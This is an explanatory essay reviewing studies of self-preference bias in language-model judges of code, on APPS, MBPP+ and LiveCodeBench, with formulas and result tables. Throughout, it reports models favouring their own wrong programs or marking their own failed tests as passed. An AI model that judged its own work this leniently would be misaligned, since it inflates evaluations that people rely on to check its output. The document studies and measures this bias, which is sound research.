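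Some APPS problems have far fewer tests than the average of 21, and several tests may check much the same thing. Long inputs are the most likely to expose a slow program, but they are hard to collect because Codeforces, one of the sites APPS problems come from, doesn't show complete tests longer than about 400 characters.

The 60% doesn't mean that most APPS solutions by any model are wrong. If a share $p$ of a model's programs is correct and a share $f$ of its wrong programs passes the tests, then the share of wrong programs among those that pass is

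$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}$$

assuming that all correct programs pass. Suppose that 5% of wrong programs pass. For a model that is right 3% of the time, 62% of the passing programs are wrong. For one that is right half of the time, it is only 5%. The AlphaCode team sampled heavily from a weak model, which gave wrong programs many chances to slip through. A stronger model's mistakes may be subtler, however, and pass more often than 5% of the time.

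Better tests let fewer wrong programs pass. For their CodeContests benchmark, the AlphaCode researchers created new tests by altering existing inputs, and kept a test only if 30 correct programs gave the same output. They also removed poorly tested problems. Together, these changes cut the share of wrong programs among those that passed from 62% to 4%, though 46% were still either wrong or too slow. Having too few tests also inflates the scores of strong models. *OJBench* (2025) found that the scores of all the models it evaluated, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell as the number of tests increased.

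But a larger test suite isn't always more reliable. According to *CodeContests+* (2025), many of the tests in CodeContests are incorrect, and a suite a quarter of the size separated right from wrong submissions more accurately. *AetherCode* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring a suite to accept all the correct solutions and reject all the wrong ones that its makers have collected. Models can help write tests, but in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), about a quarter of the model-written tests for APPS that the researchers could check were invalid.

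Tests can also fail a correct program. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gives an example from TACO, another collection of programming problems. The task is to divide two numbers, with a permitted error of 0.001. A correct program prints ten decimal places, and the tests reject it because they compare its output with the stored answer character by character.

Sometimes the code that runs the tests is at fault. Farrag found that the MBPP tests released with an earlier study of code judges never ran, so every function that loaded without an error passed, including 252 buggy ones.

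Zhao and colleagues reduced the risk by dropping problems with few tests, although even many tests may not cover every case. The risk is greater for a study of self-preference that uses the full APPS set and treats the program that passes as the better one. If that program has a hidden bug, a judge that picks its own failing program appears to show harmful self-preference, even though both programs may be wrong. If the judge instead wrote the buggy program that passed, choosing it counts as legitimate self-preference. A weak model's passing programs are more likely to be wrong, so this second error would tend to make the self-preference of a judge like Llama 3.1 8B look more legitimate than it is.

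## Eleven models judging their own code on MBPP+

The simplest explanation of self-preference is that the model's own code is better. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by comparing the judges' choices with test results. They used contest mathematics (MATH500), the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the Python exercises of MBPP+.

### The experiment

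Eleven open models acted as judges: five sizes of Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters), four Llama models (including Llama 3.1 8B) and two sizes of Gemma 2. Each judge solved the problems and then compared its answers with those of seven other models. The weakest opponents included Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, and the strongest was GPT-4o. The others were Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2 2B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral Small.

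Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models. Several earlier studies had compared models within a single pool, where the stronger a model is, the weaker its opponents are on average, so the strongest model would choose its own answers most often even if no model were biased.

The prompt attributed the programs to "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", so it didn't reveal which one was the judge's own. The judge had to pick the more accurate function by answering "A", "B" or "T" for a tie. In the main experiment, it couldn't reason in writing first. Its verdict was whichever of the three letters it assigned the highest probability.

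Each judge compared every pair in both orders. A program needed only one favorable verdict and one tie to win, and two contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

### Three measures of self-preference

An invented example with ten problems shows how the two verdicts combine and how the paper's measures work:

| Problem | Judge's program | Opponent's program | Verdict with own program first | Verdict with own program second | Result |
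|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passes | fails | own | own | own |
| 2 | passes | fails | own | own | own |
| 3 | passes | fails | own | tie | own |
| 4 | passes | fails | own | own | own |
| 5 | passes | passes | own | own | own |
| 6 | passes | passes | tie | tie | tie |
| 7 | passes | passes | own | opponent | tie |
| 8 | fails | passes | own | own | own |
| 9 | fails | passes | own | opponent | tie |
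| 10 | fails | fails | opponent | opponent | opponent |

For problem $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the judge's own program wins and 0 otherwise. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the judge's program passes the tests, and $o_i$ be 1 if the opponent's does. The self-preference ratio is the share of all $N$ problems on which the judge prefers its own program:

$$\text{self-preference ratio}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i$$

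In the example it is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

The legitimate share covers only the self-preferences where one program passes and the other fails. It is the proportion in which the judge's program is the one that passes:

$$\text{legitimate share}=\frac{\sum_i a_i\,c_i(1-o_i)}{\sum_i a_i\,c_i(1-o_i)+\sum_i a_i\,(1-c_i)\,o_i}$$

Self-preference is legitimate on problems 1 to 4 and harmful on problem 8, so the legitimate share is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Problem 5 doesn't count because both programs pass.

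The harmful propensity starts from the problems where the judge's program fails and the opponent's passes. It is the proportion of these on which the judge still prefers its own:

$$\text{harmful propensity}=\frac{\sum_i a_i\,(1-c_i)\,o_i}{\sum_i (1-c_i)\,o_i}$$

Only problems 8 and 9 qualify, and the judge chooses its own program on one of them, which gives 50%. On problem 9 it picks whichever program comes first, even though the opponent's is better. That result is a tie, so it doesn't count as harmful.

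A high legitimate share doesn't require good judgement. Suppose the judge's program is the only correct one on 90 problems and the opponent's is the only correct one on 10. A judge that always chooses its own program, without reading either, has a legitimate share of 90% and a harmful propensity of 100%.

### Better programmers prefer their own code more often

These MBPP+ results are averaged over the seven opponents. Judging accuracy is how often the judge agrees with the tests about which program is better.

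| Judge | Judging accuracy | Self-preference ratio | Legitimate share | Harmful propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3% | 6.5% | 53.4% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 7.7% | 48.5% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 35.1% | 81.0% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.5% | 12.8% | 59.5% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59.9% | 11.2% | 86.8% | 39.6% |
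| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.3% | 10.6% | 49.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2% | 28.9% | 77.2% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.2% | 24.2% | 78.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.8% | 27.1% | 89.6% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.7% | 30.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |

Models that solved more of the exercises were also better at judging solutions to them (correlation 0.899). Self-preference also rose with coding skill (correlation 0.771). Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better.

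The variation across opponents supports this. Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own program on 52.9% of the problems when the opponent was the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, on 24.1% when it was Phi-3.5-mini, and on 6.9% when it was GPT-4o. These rates would have varied much less if the judge had favoured its own code regardless of quality.

But Qwen was usually wrong the few times it preferred its own program to GPT-4o's. Its legitimate share was 97.6% against Llama 3.2 1B but only 40.0% against GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 70B preferred its own program to GPT-4o's on 19.0% of the problems, and where the tests could separate the two programs, only 10.0% of these choices were legitimate. Better code therefore explains most of a strong model's self-preference when the opponent is weak, but much less of it when the opponent is as good or better. The averages in the table don't show this because most of the seven opponents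 were weaker than the large judges.

The low self-preference ratios of the smallest judges don't show that they judge fairly. Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own program on only 7.7% of the problems, but its judging accuracy was close to guessing, so most of its results were probably contradictory verdicts that counted as ties. This makes the 7.7% hard to compare with the APPS plot in *Breaking the Mirror*. That paper's method for summaries required Llama to choose one of the two answers, so a slight preference for its own would have shown up in the score.

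Chen and colleagues later added an experiment on chatbot answers from LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They report that their findings also hold there. Because this experiment judges answers by human opinion, it is weaker evidence about correctness than the tests are.

### When the judge's own program is wrong

The five largest judges had harmful propensities between 40% and 68% on MBPP+, although none of them preferred its own program on more than 37% of all problems. Chen and colleagues also found that stronger models were more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong.

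A model can be a better judge overall and still be more stubborn about its mistakes. Take 100 invented problems on which exactly one of the two programs is correct, and ignore ties:

| | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Own program is the correct one | 90 | 50 |
| Chooses own program when it is correct | 85 | 30 |
| Chooses own program when it is wrong | 6 of 10 | 20 of 50 |
| Judging accuracy | 89% | 60% |
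| Harmful propensity | 60% | 40% |

The strong judge favors its own wrong programs at a higher rate than the weak judge does, but it has so few of them that it makes only 6 harmful choices, compared with 20 for the weak judge.

A model may prefer its own wrong program partly because it repeats, as a judge, the mistake it made as a programmer. Suppose an exercise asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list. A model that overlooks the word "distinct" sorts the list and returns the second number from the end. For the list 3, 5, 5, its program returns 5, but the right answer is 3. If the model overlooks the word again when it judges, it will mark the opponent's correct program as wrong. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, as with GPT-4-turbo's Java functions.

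The tendency for stronger models to choose their own wrong answers more often is much clearer in mathematics than in code. On MATH500, harmful propensity rose from 57.5% for the smallest Qwen model to 86.2% for the largest, which chose its own wrong answer every time against five of the seven opponents. Across all 11 judges, the correlation between judging accuracy and harmful propensity, calculated from the averages in the appendix, is about 0.5 on MATH500 and about 0.1 on MBPP+. On code, the larger Gemma model had a slightly lower harmful propensity than the smaller one, and Llama 3.3 70B had about the same as Llama 3.2 3B.

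Some of the averages also depend on very few problems. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B rarely solve an exercise that Qwen2.5 72B gets wrong, so few comparisons with them can be harmful. The 72B model's harmful propensity was 90.0% against Mistral and 87.5% against Gemma, which could mean 9 out of 10 problems and 7 out of 8. Each figure has the same weight in the average as the one for GPT-4o. Without these two opponents, Qwen2.5 72B's average falls from 62.7% to about 52%, while Qwen2.5 3B's hardly changes, at about 47%, so most of the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen models disappears.

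The figures for Llama 3.1 8B have a more basic problem, because they contradict each other. Its harmful propensity against GPT-3.5 Turbo is 74.0%. That percentage requires at least 50 problems, so Llama must have chosen its own wrong program at least 37 times. But its self-preference ratio against the same opponent is 6.1%, which means it chose its own program, right or wrong, on only about 23 of the 378 problems in MBPP+. Llama 3.2 3B's figures against GPT-4o conflict in the same way, with at least 27 harmful choices but only about 24 self-preferences.

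Perhaps the researchers calculated harmful propensity from verdicts that couldn't be ties. This would also explain why the weakest judges have an accuracy close to 50%, since frequent ties would otherwise lower it. If so, a judge that guessed would have a harmful propensity of 50%, and the average over all 11 judges on MBPP+ is 51%. The judges may simply have been unable to tell which program was right, which is the objection that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises against the measure. The 65.4% for Llama 3.1 8B is above the level of guessing, but it would be risky to rely on it while the two sets of figures disagree.

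Chen and colleagues recommend testing how well a model solves a type of problem before using it as a judge, and saving human review for the problems where it is likely to fail. The strong link between coding skill and judging accuracy supports the first recommendation. The second is harder to follow when the code has no tests, because nobody knows in advance which of the judge's own programs are wrong. Knowing that the model does poorly on a certain type of problem, such as those about dates, would at least help reviewers decide which programs to check.

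### Reasoning before the verdict

The researchers then let some of the judges reason in writing. For standard reasoning, they asked the same models to explain their judgment before the verdict. For long reasoning, they switched to versions of Llama and Qwen that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Harmful propensity on MBPP+ fell in every case:

| Judge | No reasoning | Standard reasoning | Long reasoning (DeepSeek version) |
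|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 34.8% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.7% | 32.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.6% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |

With standard reasoning, the judges wrote between about 100 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. The DeepSeek versions wrote between 1,200 and 1,500, which is enough to work through several inputs step by step. In the example with the list 3, 5, 5, a judge that does this might notice that one program returns the same number twice in the ranking, even if the judge missed the word "distinct" at first.

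No reasoning versus standard reasoning is the cleaner comparison, because the same model judges the same programs. With standard reasoning, harmful propensity fell by 9 to 20 percentage points for four of the judges. It fell by 44 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but the starting figure of 65.4% is doubtful.

The DeepSeek versions are different models, and they judged their own programs. They also seem to have failed more of the exercises. Against GPT-4o, the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B had a harmful propensity of 28.0%, which fits 7 out of 25 problems. The DeepSeek version's was 1.6%, which requires at least 61 problems. If many of the extra failures were obvious, such as unfinished programs, the judge could have rejected them without much reasoning. The very low figures in the last column may therefore overstate how much long reasoning helps.

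Reasoning helped less on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU. Llama 3.3 70B's harmful propensity there fell only from 73.4% to 68.5% with standard reasoning, and the DeepSeek version's was still 61.9%. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning is more useful for tasks that require it. A judge can check a program by tracing it on a particular input, but longer reasoning may not correct a historical date the judge has wrong.

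For these experiments, the researchers report only how often judges chose their own wrong answers. A judge could improve on this measure by becoming harsher on all code, including its own correct programs. A judge that was never biased towards its own programs could also improve by getting better at spotting bugs. To separate favouritism from poor judging, readers would need to know how often the same judge accepts another model's wrong program on the same problem.

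## Comparing a model's own wrong code with another model's wrong code

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong program with how often it votes for another model's wrong program. It repeats the experiment of Chen and colleagues with the same eleven judges and seven opponents, and adds a control for problem difficulty. The researchers suspected that a model that can't solve a problem often can't judge solutions to it either. Such a judge will often vote for its own wrong program, but it will vote for another model's just as often. A biased judge should choose the wrong program more often when that program is its own.

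### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

The paper starts from the gap in the APPS plot, which is the judge's self-assessed score minus the share of comparisons it deserves to win. This gap has two parts:

$$\text{gap}=\underbrace{(1-w)\,u}_{\text{unearned credit}}-\underbrace{w\,(1-m)}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. The average probability that the judge picks its own answer is $u$ when that answer should lose and $m$ when it should win.

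Suppose a judge's own answers deserve to win 40% of its comparisons, and it votes for them with probability 0.70 when they should lose and 0.95 when they should win. It wrongly votes for itself in 0.6 × 0.70 = 42% of all comparisons and wrongly votes against itself in 0.4 × 0.05 = 2%, so it votes for itself 40 percentage points more often than it should. Nearly all of this gap comes from votes for answers that should have lost.

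The two parts can also offset each other. A judge that guesses, giving every program a score of 0.5, has no preference for its own code. Its gap is zero against an equally good rival, because it overrates itself as often as it underrates itself. Against a much better rival its gap is large, because unearned credit far outweighs unrecognised merit.

The researchers therefore study $u$ on its own. It is similar to Chen and colleagues' harmful propensity, but it averages probabilities instead of counting choices. A judge that guesses also has a high $u$, so the value means little without a comparison.

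### Swapping one wrong program for another

The earlier exercise about the second-largest distinct number in a list shows how the control works. Suppose the judge's program overlooks duplicates and GPT-4o's program is correct. The judge compares the two without being told who wrote them and gives its own program a probability of, say, 0.60. The researchers then replace the judge's program with one from another model that also failed the exercise, keep GPT-4o's program as the opponent, and ask the judge again. If the judge gives the replacement 0.55, only 0.05 of the original 0.60 still needs explaining.

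The researchers call the model that supplies the replacement a proxy. They show each pair in both orders and average the probabilities, and if several models failed the exercise, they average over all of them. For problem $i$, the difference is

$$d_i=s_i(\text{own})-\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}s_i(\text{proxy}_k)$$

where $s_i$ is the probability that the judge votes for the program in brackets over the opponent's, and $K_i$ is the number of proxies. The average difference over all problems is the excess, the part of the judge's vote for its own wrong programs that the control doesn't account for. Here is an invented example:

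| Problem | Vote for own wrong program | Average vote for proxies' wrong programs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The excess is only 5 percentage points, but without the control this judge seems to have a serious problem because it gives its own wrong programs 55% of the vote.

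A paired t-test then checks whether the excess could be due to chance:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(d)/N}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference and $N$ is the number of problems. The test is one-sided, so only a positive $\bar d$ counts as evidence of bias. In the example, $t$ is 1.4, and a judge with no preference would produce a value at least that high about 12% of the time. If each difference occurred ten times, for a total of 50 problems, $t$ would be about 5 and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

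Comparing votes on the same problem makes the test much more sensitive. The judge's votes for itself range from 0.20 to 0.90, mostly because some mistakes are easier to spot than others, but the differences between votes on the same problem range only from −0.05 to 0.15.

### Results on MBPP+

In the table below, the vote for proxies is the vote for the judge's own wrong programs minus the excess. The p-value is the probability of an excess at least this large if the judge had no preference for its own code.

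| Judge | Vote for own wrong programs | Vote for proxies' wrong programs | Excess (points) | Wrong programs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.1% | 50.5% | −0.4 | 107 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.0% | 38.4% | 6.6 | 73 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25.8% | 18.9% | 6.9 | 72 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.3% | 14.8% | 0.5 | 56 | 0.408 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 | 45 | 0.001 |
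| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.0% | 28.3% | −0.3 | 147 | 0.778 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 28.6% | 1.0 | 107 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.8% | 31.3% | 6.5 | 83 | below 0.0001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 29.7% | 9.0 | 63 | below 0.0001 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.9% | 22.9% | 0.0 | 104 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 32.6% | 8.4 | 65 | 0.012 |

Qwen2.5 3B votes for other models' wrong programs just as often as for its own. It looks like the most biased judge without the control only because it can't judge the code. Qwen2.5 72B has one of the lower uncorrected figures but the largest excess over the control, because it is good at rejecting other models' wrong programs and noticeably worse at rejecting its own.

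Seven of the eleven judges have an excess that is significant at the 5% level. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the APPS plot, is one of them, but its excess is only one percentage point. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of that model, and it suggests that Llama hardly favours its own code on short exercises when it isn't told which program is its own. APPS problems are harder, so Llama will fail more of them and have more trouble judging the solutions. Poor judgement therefore probably explains at least part of the APPS gap, though a label identifying Llama's program could have added some real favouritism.

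Strong models make fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer problems to test them on. Qwen2.5 72B had 45 wrong programs, so its excess has a margin of error of about 6 points. Results against individual opponents are even less certain, and much of the variation between them is probably chance. Gemma 2 27B had an excess of 21.3 points against GPT-4o and −4.2 against Llama 3.2 1B, and Qwen2.5 14B had 14.6 against Mistral Small and −12.8 against Phi-3.5-mini.

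The control also makes the difference between strong and weak judges clearer. In Chen and colleagues' code results, judging accuracy was almost unrelated to harmful propensity. Its correlation with the excess in the table above is about 0.6, although with only eleven judges the true correlation could easily be much weaker or stronger.

### What "a tenth of the bias" means

The researchers applied the control to 37,448 comparisons across nine datasets and concluded that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference bias remains after it. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant. For code, they report that the control removes 89.3% of the measured bias, but this average seems to leave out Qwen2.5 72B. Including that model lowers the figure to 86.6%, so about 13% of the bias remains on MBPP+.

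These percentages are easy to misread. The starting amount includes every vote for a judge's own wrong answer, even those it would cast by guessing, and few people would call all of those bias. The average also combines judges that favour themselves with judges that favour others, which partly cancel out, so a particular model can have a substantial bias even when the average is small. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, gave its own wrong programs about two thirds more of its vote than it gave the proxies' wrong programs.

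Results on other tasks vary widely. On MATH500, a set of contest mathematics problems, only two of the eleven judges still favored their own wrong answers significantly more than the proxies'. Seven did so on MMLU's general-knowledge questions, where Llama 3.3 70B favored its own wrong answers 23.3 points more than the proxies'. The researchers suggest that models may be responding to a persuasive style of explanation learned in training. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had the opposite bias, favoring other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more than their own.

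### Why the uncorrected figures are lower than before

Even before the control is applied, nine of the eleven judges look less biased on MBPP+ than they did in the original study. Qwen2.5 72B falls from 62.7% to 25.8%, Llama 3.1 8B from 65.4% to 29.6% and Qwen2.5 32B from 50.2% to 15.3%. The figures for Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 27B are slightly higher.

The most likely reason is the scoring. Chen and colleagues count each pair as all or nothing, and a vote for one program in one order and a tie in the other count as a win for that program. Suppose a judge sees its own wrong program first and gives it a probability of 0.50, with 0.30 for a tie and 0.20 for the opponent. In the other order, it gives its own program 0.20, a tie 0.60 and the opponent 0.20. The verdicts are "own" and "tie", so the pair counts as fully harmful. The newer study averages the two probabilities for the judge's own program,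 0.50 and 0.20, which gives 0.35. Averaging can also raise a figure, because two contradictory verdicts count as zero under the old rule even when the judge gave its own program some probability.

The experiments with written reasoning support this explanation. A judge that has just argued for a verdict usually gives it a probability close to 1, so the two scoring methods should produce similar results. With reasoning, the studies report 21.1% and 22.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, and both report 30.1% for Qwen2.5 32B. For the five judges in both experiments, the figures differ by at most 8 points with reasoning and by up to 36 points without it.

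The excess should depend less on the scoring rule than the uncorrected figures do, because the same rule applies to both the judge's program and the proxy's.

### Are the two wrong programs equally wrong?

The control assumes that the proxy's program is about as good as the judge's, but the tests show only that both programs fail. A program that crashes on every list is much easier to reject than one that mishandles duplicates, though both are wrong.

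When a strong model fails a problem, most of the other models that fail it are weaker, and their programs may contain cruder errors. The strong judge would then reject those programs more readily than its own, which would look like favouritism. A weak judge has many stronger proxies, whose wrong programs may look more convincing than its own, so the control could hide a real bias. MBPP+ roughly shows large excesses for strong judges and none for weak ones, but this pattern could arise even if both favour their own code equally.

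To check the matching, the researchers compared how often each judge's answers beat the opponent's with how often its proxies' answers did, and found a correlation of 0.85. They also argue that a much stronger model rarely fails the same problems as the judge, so it seldom serves as a proxy. That is true, but a much weaker model fails nearly all of them and will serve as a proxy very often. The correlation doesn't show that the judge's and proxies' wrong answers are similar in quality, because it measures only overall success.

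A stricter check used only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over mathematics, general knowledge and code, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5 72B, from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5 32B and from 4.4 to 2.1 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only Qwen2.5 72B still had an excess clearly above zero. Most of the negative values for other judges moved closer to zero. These changes would be expected if poor matching had exaggerated the differences between judges.

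The paper describes the results of this check as consistent with the main ones and mentions two judges whose excess changed sign, but its figures show three. The figures also don't fit the main results very well, because Gemma 2 27B starts with an average of −6.8 points here, although its excess was positive on all three benchmarks. The check is a reason to doubt the exact size of the excess for strong judges, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate to replace it.

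Excluding proxies from the judge's own family, such as other Qwen models for a Qwen judge, also made little difference to the overall results. If a judge favored its whole family's style, those proxies would make its bias look smaller. Varying the number of proxies per problem made little difference either.

The control also doesn't rule out that the judge repeats the mistake it made when it wrote its own program. A judge that again overlooks the word "distinct" in the problem will accept its own program but reject a proxy's program that returns the smallest number in the list. This would look like favouritism even though the judge would accept any program with the same mistake, whoever wrote it.

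The researchers partly addressed this by using only proxies that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. For example, both responses to a multiple-choice question might choose C and differ only in their explanations. With this restriction, the excess rose from 4.4 to 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, and was 11.8 points for Qwen2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B. Agreement on the answer evidently doesn't explain the whole preference for these three models. Programs have no single final answer to match, so a comparable test for code would need two programs that fail the same tests with the same wrong outputs.

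The paper also measures how undecided the judges were, using the entropy of the vote:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This measure is 1 when the judge gives its own program a probability of 0.5 and 0 when the judge is certain. Judges that were undecided about their own wrong answers tended to be similarly undecided about the proxies' wrong answers (correlation 0.85). The researchers attribute the uncertainty to the problem rather than to who wrote the code. The correlation fits that explanation, but it would also appear if some judges were more decisive than others on everything.

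### Reasoning before the verdict, tested again

Chen and colleagues had found that written reasoning makes judges less likely to choose their own wrong programs. The newer study asked whether it also reduces the excess. It tested five of the judges, with these results on MBPP+:

| Judge | Own wrong programs, no reasoning | Own wrong programs, reasoning | Excess, no reasoning (points) | Excess, reasoning (points) |
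|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 22.1% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 26.8% | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.0% | 27.0% | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25.8% | 37.3% | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.3% | 30.1% | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The excess fell for four of the five judges and remained significant only for Llama 3.3 70B. But when the two larger Qwen models reasoned, they voted more often for both their own wrong programs and the proxies', so they seem to have become worse at rejecting wrong code in general. Reasoning had appeared to help both models under Chen and colleagues' scoring.

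The researchers conclude that reasoning helps only inconsistently. The strongest evidence comes from mathematics, where the excess with reasoning doubled from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5 7B and rose from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5 14B. On MMLU, four of the five judges voted for their own wrong answers more often when they reasoned, but the excess fell for all five.

These comparisons are inexact because the sets of problems differ. On MBPP+, Llama 3.3 70B has 63 wrong programs in the test without reasoning and 196 in the test with it. If the additional problems were easier to judge, the excess could have fallen even if reasoning had no effect.

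### Pairing answers of equal quality

The wrong-answer control needs a way to identify wrong answers, such as tests. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without one. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. An unbiased judge should show no preference for its own answer in such a pair.

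Each judge saw the pairs in both orders. The bias is

$$\beta=\rho-\rho_0$$

where $\rho$ is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times. For the baseline $\rho_0$, the judge compared equally good answers by two other models, and the researchers counted how often it chose a designated one of them both times.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to prefer the other model's answer (−0.229). Eight judges significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others. Llama 3.3 70B was one of those nine (−0.151) but had favoured its own wrong programs on MBPP+, so a model's bias on one task is evidently a poor guide to its bias on another.

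As defined, the baseline can't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. The calculation counts every pair of other models twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline is always half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that likes long answers and writes them will still appear to favour itself. The baseline does correct for inconsistency. Llama 3.1 8B had a baseline of 8.0%, so it gave the same verdict in both orders for only about 16% of the other models' pairs.

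The method also relies on scores from two models. Three experts grouped answers they considered equally good, and their groups agreed with the scores on 79.8% of pairs in a sample chosen to be difficult. That agreement is reasonable for everyday advice, such as how to clean a showerhead, but only three of the 100 requests asked for code. Two programs can receive the same score for clarity, depth and logic even if one fails its tests. For code, it would be safer to pair programs that both pass a thorough set of tests, so that a judge's preference for its own program is unlikely to reflect a difference in correctness.

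## GPT-5 and eleven other judges predicting test results on LiveCodeBench

The judges in the swapped-program experiment were open models from 2024, and the exercises were short. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave contest problems to newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 correctly predicted 97% of the test results. But when a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say the program had passed if GPT-5 had written it.

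### One question for each test

Twelve models each wrote programs for 177 LiveCodeBench problems from January 2025 onwards, and all twelve then judged all the programs. The problems have 5,685 hidden tests in total, about 32 each. For every program and every test, the judge predicts whether the program passes, without running the code. Pombal and colleagues ran the programs, so they can check each judge's roughly 68,000 predictions against the actual results. Each prompt contains only one program, which rules out position bias.

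A false pass is a failed test that the judge marks as passed. The researchers compare how often this happens with the judge's own programs and with those of unrelated models:

$$\text{false-pass ratio}=\frac{f(\text{own})}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}f(k)}$$

Here $f(k)$ is the share of model $k$'s failed tests that the judge marks as passed, and $n$ is the number of models from other families. A ratio of 1 means the judge is as lenient towards its own code as towards other models' code. The measure extends the harmful propensity of Chen and colleagues by adding this comparison with other models.

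A very accurate judge can still have a large ratio. If it predicts a pass for 20% of the tests its own code failed and 1% of the tests other models' code failed, the ratio is 20, although both rates are low. A less accurate judge that predicts a pass for half of the tests other models' code failed can't have a ratio above 2, even if it predicts that its own code passes every test.

### The absolute rates

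| Judge | Accuracy | Own failed tests | False passes, own code | False passes, unrelated models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 337 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 578 | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 1,849 | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 853 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1,042 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 2,944 | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 |
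| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 2,095 | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 2,905 | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 79% | 1,347 | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1,772 | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 1,962 | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 953 | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 predicted a pass for 128 of the 337 tests that its own solutions had failed, but for only 252 of the 17,722 that unrelated models' solutions had failed. Its own failures are such a small part of the 68,000 questions that these errors hardly affect its overall accuracy. For eight of the twelve judges, the ratio of the error rate on their own failures to the rate on unrelated models' failures is significantly above 1.

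The ratio is a poor measure of how much a judge distorts a benchmark score. If GPT-5 had been as strict with its own code as with unrelated models' code, it would have given itself about 122 fewer false passes, or 2.1% of all the tests. For Llama 4 Maverick, whose ratio is only 1.34, the figure is 416, or 7.3%. Maverick fails many more tests, so even a modest preference for its own code adds more to its score.

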